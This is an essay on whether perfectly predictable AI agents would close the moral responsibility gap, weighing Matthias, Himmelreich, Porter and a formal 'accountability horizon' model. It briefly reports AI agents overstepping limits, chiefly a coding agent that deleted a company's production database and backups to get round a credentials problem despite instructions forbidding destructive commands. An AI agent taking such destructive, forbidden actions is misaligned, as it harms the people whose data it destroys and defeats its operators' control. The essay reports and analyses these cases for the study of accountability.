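# Would perfectly predictable AI agents close the responsibility gap?

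## What the responsibility gap is, and four things "predictable" can mean

A responsibility gap exists when it seems fitting to hold someone responsible for a harm, but nobody meets the conditions for responsibility. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) credits the idea to the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who introduced it in 2004 when writing about machines that learn. Philosophers and lawyers now apply the idea to AI agents. These are software systems that pursue a goal over many steps, using tools such as a file manager or a payment service, without a person approving each step. A common explanation of the gap is that nobody can tell in advance what such a system will do. If that is the whole explanation, a perfectly predictable agent would leave no gap.

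A hypothetical company stores records for small businesses and runs a maintenance agent that has permission to delete files. One morning, a receptionist at a dental clinic, one of the company's clients, moves the patient records into a folder whose name begins with "old". That evening, a technician tells the agent to free some disk space, and the agent deletes the folder, which holds the only copy of the records.

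Suppose nobody could have known that the agent would delete the clinic's folder. It had run for a year without trouble, its maker's tests had found no such behavior, and no one at the company had any reason to think about how a dental clinic names its folders. Everyone the clinic might blame then has a decent excuse. Now suppose instead that the operations manager knew that afternoon that the agent would delete the folder, and let the job run because stopping it was a nuisance. Almost everyone would readily blame the manager. The agent does the same thing in both cases, so missing knowledge can seem to be the whole problem.

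Companies have already suffered losses of this kind. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which supplies software to car-rental businesses. The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* reports that the agent had run into mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted a storage volume to get round them, although its instructions prohibited destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked for them. In October, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) relayed a report that an agent had wiped the final cut of a Swedish reality competition.

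Three roles matter here: the developer builds the model or the agent, the deployer puts it to work, and the user gives it tasks. In the example of the clinic's records, these are a software maker, the storage company and the technician. In the real case of PocketOS, two firms shared the developer's role, because the agent came from Cursor and ran on a model from Anthropic. None of these parties writes down each act in advance. The agent's acts depend on its policy, a rule for what to do in each situation, which it has usually learned in training. This makes it hard to blame any one person, according to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), because users, developers and deployers all lack complete control over the agent. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) leaves open whether the owner, the user who triggered the act or the deploying organisation should answer for it.

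### What it takes to be responsible

Philosophers usually hold that a person who causes a harm is responsible for it only if she meets two conditions. The control condition is that she had suitable control over what happened, and the epistemic condition is that she knew, or should have known, the relevant facts.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) gives an example of someone who lacks control. A scientist is carrying a glass tube of toxins when a fly gets into her eye. She stumbles, and the escaping toxins kill her colleagues. She knew what was in the tube, but she did not choose to drop it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives an example of someone who lacks knowledge. John presses a button on a wall, which starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. If John thought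 the button was a light switch, he had full control over pressing it but did not know it would start the treadmill.

An earlier choice may undermine either excuse. John may have thrown away the booklet that explained the button, or walked past a sign describing what it did. A driver who runs a red light cannot excuse herself by saying she didn't know the rule, because drivers have a duty to know it. Similarly, if a man with epilepsy drives knowing that he may have a seizure, then has one and hits a cyclist, few people would accept his loss of control as an excuse. For the clinic's records, this shifts attention from the evening of the deletion, when the technician may have been at home, to the day the company gave the agent permission to delete.

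Philosophers disagree about how much a person must have foreseen to deserve blame. Some require a belief that exactly the kind of event that occurred might happen. Others, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, require only a more general belief, such as that someone might get hurt. If a general belief is enough, a company that knows its agent occasionally deletes the wrong thing may already know enough to deserve blame. It may not know enough under the stricter view, and blame would then depend much more on whether the company could predict what the agent would do.

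Philosophers also disagree about what counts as suitable control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* summarises an influential account by Fischer and Ravizza, on which a person controls her conduct when it comes from a process of her own that responds to reasons. A hypnotised person therefore lacks control. Most philosophers keep this condition separate from the epistemic one, though a few make knowledge a part of control, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*. If the two conditions are separate, a clerk who reads an infallible forecast of the maintenance agent's deletion, but cannot stop the job or warn anyone, has all the knowledge she could need and still lacks control.

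The clinic's owner may want several things from the company, and the word "responsible" covers them all. Culpability means deserving blame for a wrong. Answerability means owing others an account of one's part in a harm, whether or not one is to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call something close to this "moral accountability", a duty to explain one's reasons and actions, and they read Matthias as writing only about culpability. Legal liability is separate from both. Porter, Habli and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Responsibility Gap and the Increasing Autonomy of Systems*, note that criminal law tends to protect people who lack moral fault, whereas civil law can make someone liable without any. The company might therefore owe the clinic money even if nobody at the company did anything blameworthy.

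Unpredictability may excuse people from blame but still leave them answerable. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) discusses people who hand a stream of work to an agent that handles dozens of items an hour. Requiring control and foresight of each item "would deliver a gap by construction", since giving up that control is the point of delegating. The paper instead proposes a strict form of moral answerability, under which the person answers for whether she gave the agent the right priorities and whether her checks matched the risk. The storage company could give such an account however surprising the deletion was, because it knows why it granted the permission and how often anyone looked at the logs.

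A responsibility gap is also different from not knowing who is responsible. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* illustrates the difference with chewing gum. If you step on gum that someone dropped, that person is to blame, even though you will never find them. If the deletion left a responsibility gap, the gap would remain even if we knew every fact about the deletion, because nobody met the conditions for responsibility.

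### Four grades of predictability

An agent is repeatable if it gives the same output whenever the input is exactly the same. If the company's disk were restored to its state that evening and the agent were given the same instruction, it would delete the same folder. Engineers value this property, but it is unrelated to how well the agent does the job. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures a looser version of repeatability by running each task several times, taking the share *p* of runs that succeed, and scoring the task (2*p* − 1)². An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, but so does one that always fails, so an agent that erased the clinic's records on every rerun would get a perfect score for consistency.

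Predictable on average means that people know the rate of failure without knowing which cases will fail. Suppose the company finds from its logs that one job in every 10,000 ends in a wrongful deletion. An insurer could set a premium from that figure, but the technician could not use it to decide whether to run tonight's job. Rabanser and colleagues observe that accuracy alone cannot distinguish an agent that fails on particular, recognisable tasks from one that fails equally often but at random. Zhou, Casares and colleagues, in *Predictable artificial intelligence*, illustrate this with six imaginary self-driving systems, all with an average performance of 62.5 per cent. Some of the systems' failures depend in a simple way on how winding the road is or how thick the fog is, so a driver could learn when not to use the car. For other systems the pattern, if there is one, is much harder to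 find.

When an agent fails at random, there is a limit to how accurately anyone can forecast its results. Suppose an agent has a 70 per cent chance of handling any job correctly, and nothing about a job indicates whether the agent will fail. The best available forecast is 0.7 every time. If a success counts as 1, a failure counts as 0, and the error is the squared difference between forecast and result, the lowest possible average error is 0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.21. An agent that failed every job could be forecast with zero error, so predictability shouldn't be the only thing we want from an agent.

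An agent is predictable given the input if someone who has the full input can tell what it will do before it acts. The maintenance agent's full input includes the technician's sentence, the agent's standing instructions, the names and dates of the files, and whatever its tools return during the job. Someone who understood the policy well enough could read all this and say which folders the agent would delete. If the agent is repeatable, an engineer can also rehearse the job by running it on an exact copy of the disk and looking at what is missing afterwards. Rehearsal would have saved the clinic's records, but it requires running every job twice and having someone check the copy.

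Predictable in use is a stricter condition, because the deployer must be able to foresee the agent's acts, including the inputs it will meet. When it deploys the agent, the storage company would have to know that a receptionist will one day choose a folder name beginning with "old", and that a technician will ask for disk space before she changes it. *Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues, 2022) uses this sense, defining predictability as the degree to which one can answer the question of what an AI system will do. Predictability then depends on whether people can foresee the outcome at deployment, not on whether it follows logically from the way the system works. The paper argues that even a system with no errors of design or development can produce results that are formally correct but unwanted and unforeseeable at deployment.

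"Perfectly predictable" can therefore mean predictable given the input or predictable from what the company knows. If the maintenance agent follows a published rule to delete every folder whose name begins with "old" and nothing else, anyone with a list of the folders can predict what it will delete. The clinic's loss still surprises the company, because it did not have the list. The company may have been careless in not guessing that some client would eventually pick such a name, but being careless about that risk does not require anyone to have foreseen this deletion.

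The mathematics in Zhou and colleagues can express both meanings. Their simpler measure uses *p*(*V* | *i*, *s*, *u*), the probability of a valid result *V* given the input *i*, the system *s* and the user *u*, so the forecaster sees the task before making the forecast. A broader version uses everything known up to a time *t* to predict validity at a later time *t* + *h*. When *h* is greater than zero, the relevant input may not exist yet, and anyone forecasting the agent also has to forecast what happens in the clinic.

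None of this depends on the agent containing any randomness. A system is deterministic if its state at one time, together with the laws it obeys, fixes what comes next. On the determinist's view, as Lander University's philosophy site explains it, someone who knew a coin's exact shape and mass, the force of the throw, the humidity and the wind could work out whether it would land heads or tails. Nobody at a football match has those measurements, so the toss remains a fair way to choose ends. In the clinic's case, the missing information is the name of a folder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* describes predictability by finite beings and determinism as "simply not logically connected at all". Predictability doesn't require determinism either, since an agent with a random element could have a very steady failure rate.

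### One claim that is really two

The view that accountability problems with AI agents come down to unpredictability combines two claims, that unpredictability creates the gap and that removing it would close the gap. People who hold one often assume the other, but either could be true alone. Several obstacles may stand between a harm and a responsible person, and removing one may leave the rest. Foreknowledge might also be enough to make the operations manager culpable even in a company where responsibility was missing for some other reason, such as a muddled division of duties. Zhou and colleagues call predictability "an essential precondition" for, among other things, liability and control. That is weaker than claiming that predictability would close the gap, because a precondition can be met without securing liability or control.

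Gaps without unpredictability would count against the causal claim. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that bureaucracies and corporations produced such gaps in culpability before learning machines did, through the problem of many hands. When many people each contribute a little to a harm, it is difficult to find an individual who is responsible. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* takes the opposite view of many hands, using the example of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. Several people were to blame for that disaster, and the difficulty was working out how much blame each deserved. If a gap requires that nobody meets the conditions for responsibility, the ferry disaster is not an example of one, and critics of the causal claim need a case in which each contribution is too slight or too innocent to deserve blame.

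Reverse cases, in which an agent is thoroughly unpredictable but somebody is plainly culpable, would also weaken the causal claim. The driver with epilepsy may be one, since he could not predict the seizure but knew the risk. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* relies on his case, but allows that a gap may remain where people neither foresaw the consequences nor could have. A defender of the causal claim can limit it to those situations, but would then have to show that AI agents often cause harm in them.

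If people could predict an agent's acts and still nobody was responsible for a harm it caused, that would be strong evidence against the claim that predictability cures the responsibility gap. The clerk who has an infallible forecast but cannot act on it suggests looking for cases where people can foresee a harm but not prevent it, although his example proves little if his manager could have stopped the job. The strength of the claim also depends on which kind of perfect prediction it means. If it means prediction given the input, it fails to hold up wherever deployers cannot get the input in time. That problem does not refute a claim about prediction in use, because a deployer who foresaw every act and every circumstance, and could intervene, might well have no excuse left. The objection would then be that no deployer is ever in that position, and answering it requires evidence about how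 agents behave when other people, other software and sometimes saboteurs supply their inputs.

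## The case that unpredictability creates the gap

The best-known argument that unpredictability creates the gap is also the oldest. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from the way people already assign responsibility for ordinary machines. If a machine works as its maker specified, they hold the operator responsible for what happens, and if it doesn't, they hold the maker responsible. He argues that machines that learn fit neither half of this arrangement:

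1. We can justly hold a person responsible for something only if she had control over it.
2. The maker of a machine passes control to the operator through the operating manual, which lists what the machine will do in normal use.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules while in use, so no manual can list what it will do, and its maker cannot predict it either.
4. Some of the machine's acts are therefore outside the control of both maker and operator, and nobody else controls them.
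5. So we cannot justly hold anyone responsible for those acts.

Matthias takes the word "control" from Fischer and Ravizza and defines it broadly. On his definition, a person has control only if she knows the particular facts surrounding her action, can decide freely, and has suitable alternatives to choose from. Failures of prediction matter so much in his argument because this definition makes knowledge part of control. Someone who cannot tell what a machine will do therefore lacks control, even if she has her hand on the switch.

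He uses a candle to illustrate how a manual works. Candles rarely come with instructions, but everyone knows how to use one and what it may do. A man who burns down his house while using a candle properly is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible, because candles don't explode in normal use.

The problem starts when a machine's normal use has no fixed description. Matthias imagines an adaptive elevator, of a kind that tall office buildings already had in 2004, which learns the building's traffic patterns to shorten waiting times. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, causing a considerable loss. The manufacturer has an excuse, because the elevator had changed its own parameters since leaving the factory and nobody there could have predicted or prevented that wait. A mathematician might prove that the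 algorithm will eventually minimize overall waiting time, but the proof would not rule out bad waits before then.

Matthias says better engineering would not remove these errors, because the elevator learns by trial and error. During a week-long conference on the 34th floor, idle elevators should learn to wait there. When it ends they have to unlearn this, and some will presumably wait on the wrong floor the next morning. His other examples have higher stakes. In one, an advanced version of Sony's robot dog AIBO learns that galloping saves its battery, and it runs into a small child. Matthias asks whether the manufacturer, the parents or nobody is responsible, and suspects that nobody is. That is less obvious than in the elevator's case, because a designer who lets a robot experiment with its gait in family homes might well have thought of collisions.

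In a footnote, Matthias allows that the elevator's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators if the manual failed to advertise the dangers properly. He calls this "a different point", but it is a large concession, because it means someone may be responsible for the sale even if no one is responsible for the wait. Later replies build on the same thought. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, for example, takes the view that people who delegate are answerable because they had an earlier opportunity to take precautions.

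### From coder to creator

Matthias supports the claim about lost control with a short history of programming. A conventional programmer, or "coder", writes every statement, can inspect the program at any moment, and is rightly to blame for its errors. A programmer who works in a logic-based language supplies facts and rules and lets the system search for deductions. She may not know the order in which it proceeds, but she can still read and correct the rules. She can't do this with a neural network, because what it has learned is stored in a large table of numerical weights. She has to infer what it has learned by testing it on examples.

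Reinforcement learning, the method behind the elevator, goes further because the system keeps learning in use, so earlier tests may no longer describe its behaviour. In genetic programming, a process modelled on evolution writes the program itself. Finally, the maker of an autonomous agent, whom Matthias calls a creator of "software organisms", may be unable to see it act and so learn of a fault too late to intervene.

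Only some of these changes make a machine harder to predict. Unreadable weights and continued learning do, but an agent that acts out of sight, or too fast for anyone to supervise, could escape control even if its behaviour were predictable. Matthias treats speed as a separate obstacle in his conclusion. In *From coder to creator* (2009), he adds that machines have an "epistemic advantage" over their human supervisors because of their wider range of sensors, faster processing and perfect memory.

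Both kinds of obstacle appear in his story of a technician who steers a vehicle on Mars by remote control and loses it down a hole during a sandstorm. The technician lacks knowledge because of the sandstorm, and control because a radio signal takes 20 minutes to travel between the planets. Any picture he receives is 20 minutes old, and his command needs another 20 minutes to arrive, so even in clear weather, he could have saved the vehicle only if the picture had shown the hole at least 40 minutes' drive ahead. In a second version, the vehicle steers itself using terrain images that it has gathered on Mars and rated for difficulty. If it falls into a hole, the programmer can say that the algorithm was suitable and correctly written, and that the vehicle relied on experience it acquired after leaving Earth.

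The argument does not apply directly to the storage company's maintenance agent if the agent's policy was fixed when its training ended. In that case, the agent had the same policy when it deleted the clinic's records as it had during the year it worked without trouble, so the premise that the machine changes its own rules in use is false. Matthias has a second argument that covers such cases. As the programmer's influence over the machine shrinks, the influence of its surroundings grows, and nobody can predict or control what a large number of users and situations will contribute. For present-day agents, *The AI Criminal Mastermind* includes text that the model has generated itself and messages from other agents among those contributions. On this version of the argument, the maintenance agent may have been predictable given its input but unpredictable in use, because nobody could predict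 what input it would receive.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) reports a similar worry from the legal scholar Selbst, who holds that many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless the system is explainable or transparent.

### Why an error rate does not satisfy Matthias

Matthias argues in a footnote that knowing roughly how often a system fails, as companies often do, is not enough for responsibility. He grants that people can predict the influence of a machine's surroundings statistically, for example that 97 per cent of elevators operate within 1 per cent of their optimal performance. But he writes that such a fact is no guarantee against errors and is therefore "not a useful answer to the responsibility question". In his view, the operator must know what the particular machine will do on the particular occasion.

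*Learning robots and human responsibility* (Marino and Tamburrini, 2006) helps explain why someone might demand perfect predictability. It examines "probably approximately correct" learning, a mathematical theory that identifies tasks for which, with probability at least 1 − δ, a machine will learn a rule that errs on at most a share ε of cases. If δ is 0.05 and ε is 0.01, we can be 95 per cent sure that the machine will get no more than one case in a hundred wrong. The guarantee doesn't limit how bad those errors will be. An elevator that fails on one ride in a hundred could satisfy the same bound whether it stops at the wrong floor or drops its passengers down the shaft. The theory also assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the training examples, and this can stop being true when a new tenant or a conference changes how people use the elevator.

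These are good reasons not to rely on an error rate alone, but statistics are still relevant. A deployer could also collect figures on how severe the errors are. Another of Matthias's examples suggests that this kind of knowledge affects who is responsible.

The example is a system that looks for lung cancer in microscope images, intended for places without an experienced pathologist. Its designers have made it very unlikely to miss a cancer. As a result, it raises more false alarms, which can cause patients great distress and expense. Matthias concludes that we cannot justly hold the programmer responsible for a false alarm "if the limitations of the machine are clearly known beforehand". He adds in a footnote that society as a whole decides to use a risky technology because it expects the benefits to outweigh the risks.

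This is hard to reconcile with Matthias's dismissal of statistics. The elevator's manufacturer has an excuse because it could not predict the error, whereas the programmer of the cancer system has one because everybody knew that errors would occur. They can only have known this statistically, since nobody knew which patients would receive a false alarm. If a hospital's directors read that 50 of every 1,000 healthy patients will get a false alarm, and buy the system without arranging a second test, they look very much like an operator who has read the manual. Matthias could correctly reply that nobody chose a false alarm for a particular patient. But a surgeon doesn't know which of her patients will suffer a complication either, and we still hold her responsible for deciding, based on the complication rate, whether to offer the operation.

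The cancer system also shows that predicting an act is different from predicting a mistake. A nurse could run the system once in advance to learn which slides it will mark as cancerous. She still wouldn't know which of those patients were healthy, because only a pathologist could tell her and the hospital doesn't have one. The argument about responsibility requires her to foresee the harm, and she may not be able to do that even if she can predict the system's output perfectly.

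In a milder version of the argument, control is a matter of degree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* summarises Matthias as arguing that the less people can control a technology or intervene in it, the less we can reasonably hold them responsible for it. Knowing a system's error rate might then narrow the gap without closing it.

### What foreknowledge would change

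If a deployer knows that an agent will do something harmful and sets it to work anyway, she has chosen the harm. This is the best reason to think that prediction would help, and it follows from Matthias's own account of control. The operations manager in the earlier example knew that the agent would delete the clinic's folder that evening. Suppose he also knew that the folder held the only copy of the records. He would then meet all of Matthias's requirements for control, because he knew the particular facts, nobody was forcing him, and he could have stopped the job.

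The manager is not excused by the fact that the agent learned its policy or that nobody can read its weights. A woman who lets her dog out knowing it will bite the postman cannot excuse herself by saying she has no idea what goes on in its head. The manager is also not excused by the fact that he had nothing against the clinic and only wanted to avoid a nuisance. His motive makes him less wicked than a saboteur, but he still put his own convenience ahead of the clinic's records.

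The argument requires one person to have all of this knowledge. If one employee knows that the agent will delete the folder and another knows what is in it, neither has chosen to destroy the only copy of the records. The person must also have a reasonable alternative. A hospital might foresee every false alarm for the coming year but be able only to accept or refuse the cancer system as a whole. Its directors might be right to accept it because of the cancers it would find. They would then be answerable for the false alarms but not culpable, and this would not be a responsibility gap, because they would have their own decision to defend.

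Matthias's later work addresses more than the prediction of single acts. *From coder to creator* proposes five criteria under which machines themselves could bear purely legal responsibility, and *The extended mind and the computational basis of responsibility ascription* (Matthias 2016) treats a person and a semi-autonomous robot as a joint agent. Other philosophers applied the original argument to new areas, as Robert Sparrow did with autonomous weapons.

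In a 2023 interview for The Irish Times' *This philosopher foresaw the biggest problem with AI*, Matthias said that the gap was widening into a "responsibility abyss", partly because people had brought more unpredictable AI into their lives. But he also said that AI "is not our main problem", and that societies already had a much bigger responsibility gap of their own making. His examples included Apple's €13 billion tax dispute and chemical companies that go on producing long-lasting pollutants. Neither example involves an unpredictable machine. If he is right about them, unpredictability may create some gaps, but accountability also fails where everyone can see what is happening and nobody has the power or the will to act.

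### The accountability horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, try to turn the worry about autonomous agents into a theorem. Their paper, from April 2026, models groups in which people and AI agents influence one another. Each member *i* of a group, human or artificial, receives a share ρᵢ of the responsibility for each type of outcome. The shares must satisfy four axioms:

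- **Attributability:** a member has a share only if its action has some causal effect on the outcome.
- **Foreseeability Bound:** a member's share is no larger than κᵢ, the probability of the outcome given what that member does and knows.
- **Non-Vacuity:** at least one member's share reaches some minimum greater than zero.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to exactly 1.

The theorem applies only to groups with a feedback cycle that includes at least one person and at least one AI agent. The clinic's case so far has no such cycle, because the technician gives an order and the agent carries it out. The two would form a cycle if the agent adjusted what it deletes according to which deletions the technician reverses, and the technician adjusted his orders according to what the agent deletes. Without such a cycle, the theorem does not establish an impossibility at any level of autonomy. Tibebu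 and Shemtaga give the example of officials who review everything their AI systems draft but give the systems no feedback in the same round of decisions.

Two kinds of autonomy enter the calculation. An agent's executive autonomy, α^X, is the probability that it acts outside what its supervisor would approve. Its epistemic autonomy, α^E, measures how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's:

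α^E = 1 − *I*(*B*ₐ; *B*ₕ) / *H*(*B*ₐ)

Here *H*(*B*ₐ) is the uncertainty in the agent's beliefs, and *I*(*B*ₐ; *B*ₕ) is how much knowing the supervisor's beliefs reduces it. Tibebu and Shemtaga multiply α^X by α^E for every AI agent that belongs to a mixed cycle and call the smallest result Λ. Their central lemma is that no member of a cycle has foresight κᵢ greater than 1 − Λ for outcomes that only the cycle's members can affect.

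The rest is short. Let |C_min| be the number of members in the smallest mixed cycle. Since no share can exceed 1 − Λ, the shares add up to at most |C_min| × (1 − Λ). Completeness requires a total of 1, so no allocation can work if |C_min| × (1 − Λ) is less than 1, which happens when

Λ > 1 − 1/|C_min|

This threshold, the "accountability horizon", is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5 for the technician and the maintenance agent. If the agent's executive autonomy is 0.9 and its epistemic autonomy is 0.8, Λ is 0.72. Each of the two can then bear at most 0.28 of the responsibility, or 0.56 together, and nobody can bear the remaining 0.44. The threshold rises to about 0.67 for a cycle of three and 0.9 for a cycle of ten, because more members share the total. Tibebu and Shemtaga ran the calculation on 3,000 randomly generated groups and found no exceptions. They note that this checks the model's internal consistency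 and is not evidence about real deployments.

Better prediction appears to remove the impossibility. Tibebu and Shemtaga's claim that transparency cannot remove it applies only at a fixed level of autonomy. In their model, transparency lowers epistemic autonomy, because the supervisor shares more of the agent's beliefs. If α^E in the example falls from 0.8 to 0.5, Λ falls to 0.45, the maximum total rises to 1.1, and the impossibility no longer holds. If the supervisor's beliefs fixed the agent's beliefs completely, α^E and Λ would both be zero.

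However, perfect prediction of what an agent does need not reduce its epistemic autonomy, because α^E concerns beliefs. The maintenance agent might privately estimate which files clients will want again, but delete every folder whose name begins with "old" regardless. A technician with a list of the folders could predict every deletion without knowing anything about the estimates, so α^E may stay close to 1.

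This example also exposes a weakness in the proof. If the technician is certain that the records will go, his foresight κ is 1 by definition. Yet the agent has independent beliefs and often does things he wouldn't approve, so Λ is well above zero and the lemma implies that his foresight is below 1. The contradiction arises because Tibebu and Shemtaga limit how much a member's knowledge can reduce uncertainty about the outcome, and infer from this a limit on how probable the outcome can be for that member. But someone who knows only that it rains on nine days in ten can expect rain tomorrow with a probability of 0.9, without any information about tomorrow in particular. The threshold therefore needs the extra assumption that nobody's foresight exceeds 1 − Λ, which the lemma was supposed to prove.

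The axioms support the view that foresight helps close the gap. If the technician contributes causally to the loss and foresees it with certainty, he can receive a responsibility share of 1, and all four axioms hold. But because software can also hold a share, an allocation can satisfy the axioms without making any person responsible for much. Giving the maintenance agent 0.9 and the technician 0.1 might be legitimate in the model, but the clinic's owner could then hold no person responsible for most of the loss.

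### Whether responsibility must add up to one

Completeness requires somebody to bear responsibility for every outcome, which rules out blameless accidents. Matthias allows for them. When the technician loses the remote-controlled vehicle on Mars, Matthias holds nobody responsible and sees no gap, and society covers the cost through taxes or insurance. Da Silva (2024) likewise holds in *Responsibility Gaps* that there is a gap only if we have a robust intuition that someone should bear responsibility. We have no such intuition if lightning destroys the storage company's disks despite every sensible precaution, so there is no gap. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* also excludes actions for which the person has an excuse. An argument for a gap therefore has to show that the harm an AI agent does is unlike the harm lightning does, which Completeness assumes without argument.

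Tibebu and Shemtaga consider a weaker axiom that requires the shares to reach only some fraction γ. The threshold becomes 1 − γ/|C_min|, so when γ is 0.5, a cycle of two has a threshold of 0.75, and the example with Λ at 0.72 falls just below it. But with any γ above zero, the axiom still requires someone to bear some responsibility for the lightning.

The model's assumption that responsibility divides into shares is also doubtful. Under the model, several people can split responsibility, but they can't each bear all of it or bear it together as a group. The essay *who is responsible*, on Indiana University's philosophy site, describes someone who wants to kill a rival trapped in a pit and recruits a million people to drop in a grain of sand each. If blame divides by shares, nobody is significantly to blame, even though the rival dies. Similarly, if two managers at the storage company each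 knew about the deletion and could have stopped it, the second manager's knowledge would not halve the first one's blame.

Tibebu and Shemtaga cite the legal doctrine of joint and several liability in support of full allocation. But the doctrine allows a court to hold each defendant liable for the whole harm, which is hard to reconcile with shares that must total 1. They accept that assigning responsibility to coalitions might restore full allocation, and that the impossibility "dissolves entirely" if only the group as a whole needs to have caused the outcome.

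The Foreseeability Bound is the most direct statement of the idea that unpredictability excuses, but it excuses too much. Suppose a man loads one chamber of a six-chamber revolver, spins it, points it at a stranger and pulls the trigger, and the stranger dies. He foresaw the death with a probability of one in six, so the axiom limits his share of responsibility to a sixth, yet almost anyone would call him fully responsible. He knew only the odds, and Matthias considers that kind of statistical knowledge useless for assigning responsibility. A defender of Matthias can point out that the man had no good reason to take the risk, whereas an elevator company has several. But this makes blame depend on whether the risk was worth taking, which a company can often judge without knowing what its machine will do next.

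## The case that whoever delegates is responsible anyway

A man who aims a partly loaded revolver at a stranger and pulls the trigger is to blame, even though he could not tell whether it would fire, because he chose the risk. Several philosophers take a similar view of AI agents: people are responsible because they decided to hand over a task, even if nobody predicted the act that did the harm. On this view, the storage company is responsible for the clinic's records because it gave the maintenance agent permission to delete files. The philosophers disagree about what connects that decision to the harm, and about whether "responsible" means blameworthy or only answerable.

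### What a commander controls

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous drone with orders to patrol a region and engage legitimate targets. It bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have signalled that they want to surrender. Those who believe in a responsibility gap say that the commander is not responsible, because she did not control the bombing. Himmelreich grants that responsibility requires control, and he grants a demanding definition of it. On his definition, a commander controls an outcome if there is an order she can give such that

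- if she gave it, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations, and
- if she did not give it, the outcome would occur in none of them.

A commander who orders a reliable drone to destroy a particular compound controls whether that happens. The commander of the patrol does not control the bombing of the column, because in similar situations the drone would have chosen another target, or none. But she does control the broader outcome that the drone goes out and bombs some targets or none. Himmelreich calls this a "probabilistic outcome" and argues that controlling it is enough to satisfy the control condition. He compares her to a killer whose machine kills one of two captives at random. Nobody would excuse the killer because he didn't control which captive died.

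Unlike the commander, the killer wants someone to die, so Himmelreich adds a case in which the person giving the order has good intentions. The leader of a mountain rescue team orders a risky attempt to save an injured climber, and both the climber and a ranger die. The leader may have decided well, but she still has to explain why she thought the attempt was worth the risk. Himmelreich accepts that the drone's commander is, strictly speaking, responsible for taking a risk and not for the deaths of these particular soldiers.

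However, controlling the probabilistic outcome amounts to controlling whether the drone flies, because a drone that flies must bomb either some targets or none. A commander who launches a weather balloon has just as much control over the outcome that it bombs either some targets or none. Launching the drone is risky because it might kill the wrong people, and the commander is to blame for taking that risk only if she knew or should have known about it. Himmelreich may therefore have answered the objection about control by making responsibility depend mostly on the epistemic condition.

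### Acting through a proxy

Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, explains why a person who delegates might be responsible for a later harm. She focuses on the hardest cases, in which nobody foresaw the harm and nobody was careless in failing to foresee it. She concedes that people in these cases often lack the control and knowledge that responsibility normally requires, but argues that they fall under an exception called tracing. Like the driver with epilepsy who knew that he might have a seizure, a drunk driver who hits a child can't use his loss of control as an excuse, because he chose to drink and then to drive.

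With a machine, responsibility traces back through a proxy to the person who delegated to it, whom Porter calls the principal. She holds that the consequences of what the proxy does are attributable to the principal (S) "as if S had acted personally". In her view, this is because the principal sets the task going, the proxy takes the principal's place, and the principal authorises it to do so. Setting something going would not be enough on its own. If someone organises a cricket match and the ball knocks a fielder unconscious, the organiser isn't responsible, because nobody on the pitch was acting in her place.

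Porter's main example is Jacinta, who lets her self-driving car take her to the supermarket. Sunlight through the trees confuses the sensors, and the car hits a child. Jacinta handed over the driving, regulators approved the car, and engineers set the limits within which it drives. All of them are principals in the decision to delegate, and all have to justify their part. The technician and the software maker in the clinic's case fit clearly into this scheme, though there may be no regulator.

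People can have to justify a decision without being to blame for it, but Porter sets a low threshold for blame. Principals avoid blame only if they took reasonable care, considered whether the risk was fair to the people exposed to it, and delegated for a purpose good enough to justify the risk. If Jacinta was using the car only to enjoy a new toy, she is partly to blame for the child's injuries, even if she used it exactly as the regulators intended.

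This seems too severe. People also drive ordinary cars for pleasure, and we don't usually blame them for accidents they could not have avoided. Porter replies that delegating to a machine adds dangers, because the machine may do something surprising when nobody can step in. But if the car were ten times safer than Jacinta, her pleasure trip would endanger children less than driving herself on a necessary errand would.

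### Accident or indirect blame

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, deny that responsibility gaps exist at all. They use a narrow definition, which they repeat in a later paper, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*. There is a gap only if an artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting, and yet no human being can be blamed for it. Their case against gaps is a dilemma:

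1. An AI agent does harm. The agent is not a moral agent, so it cannot be to blame, and no person is directly to blame, because no person performed the act.
2. Either blame is fitting for this harm or it is not.
3. If blame is not fitting, the harm was a blameless accident, and no blame is missing.
4. If blame is fitting, it falls indirectly on someone who failed earlier, such as a designer, a manufacturer or a regulator.
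5. Either way, there is no gap.

A person can be indirectly to blame without being the one who acted. Someone who sabotages a car may be to blame for a crash that happens while another person is driving. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also describe a factory where a machine injures a worker because the safety officers and managers failed to put crucial safety measures in place. The staff who ran the machine have an excuse, and the officers and managers who should have protected them are to blame. By the same reasoning, a company that uses an AI agent in order to escape blame is to blame for arranging things that way.

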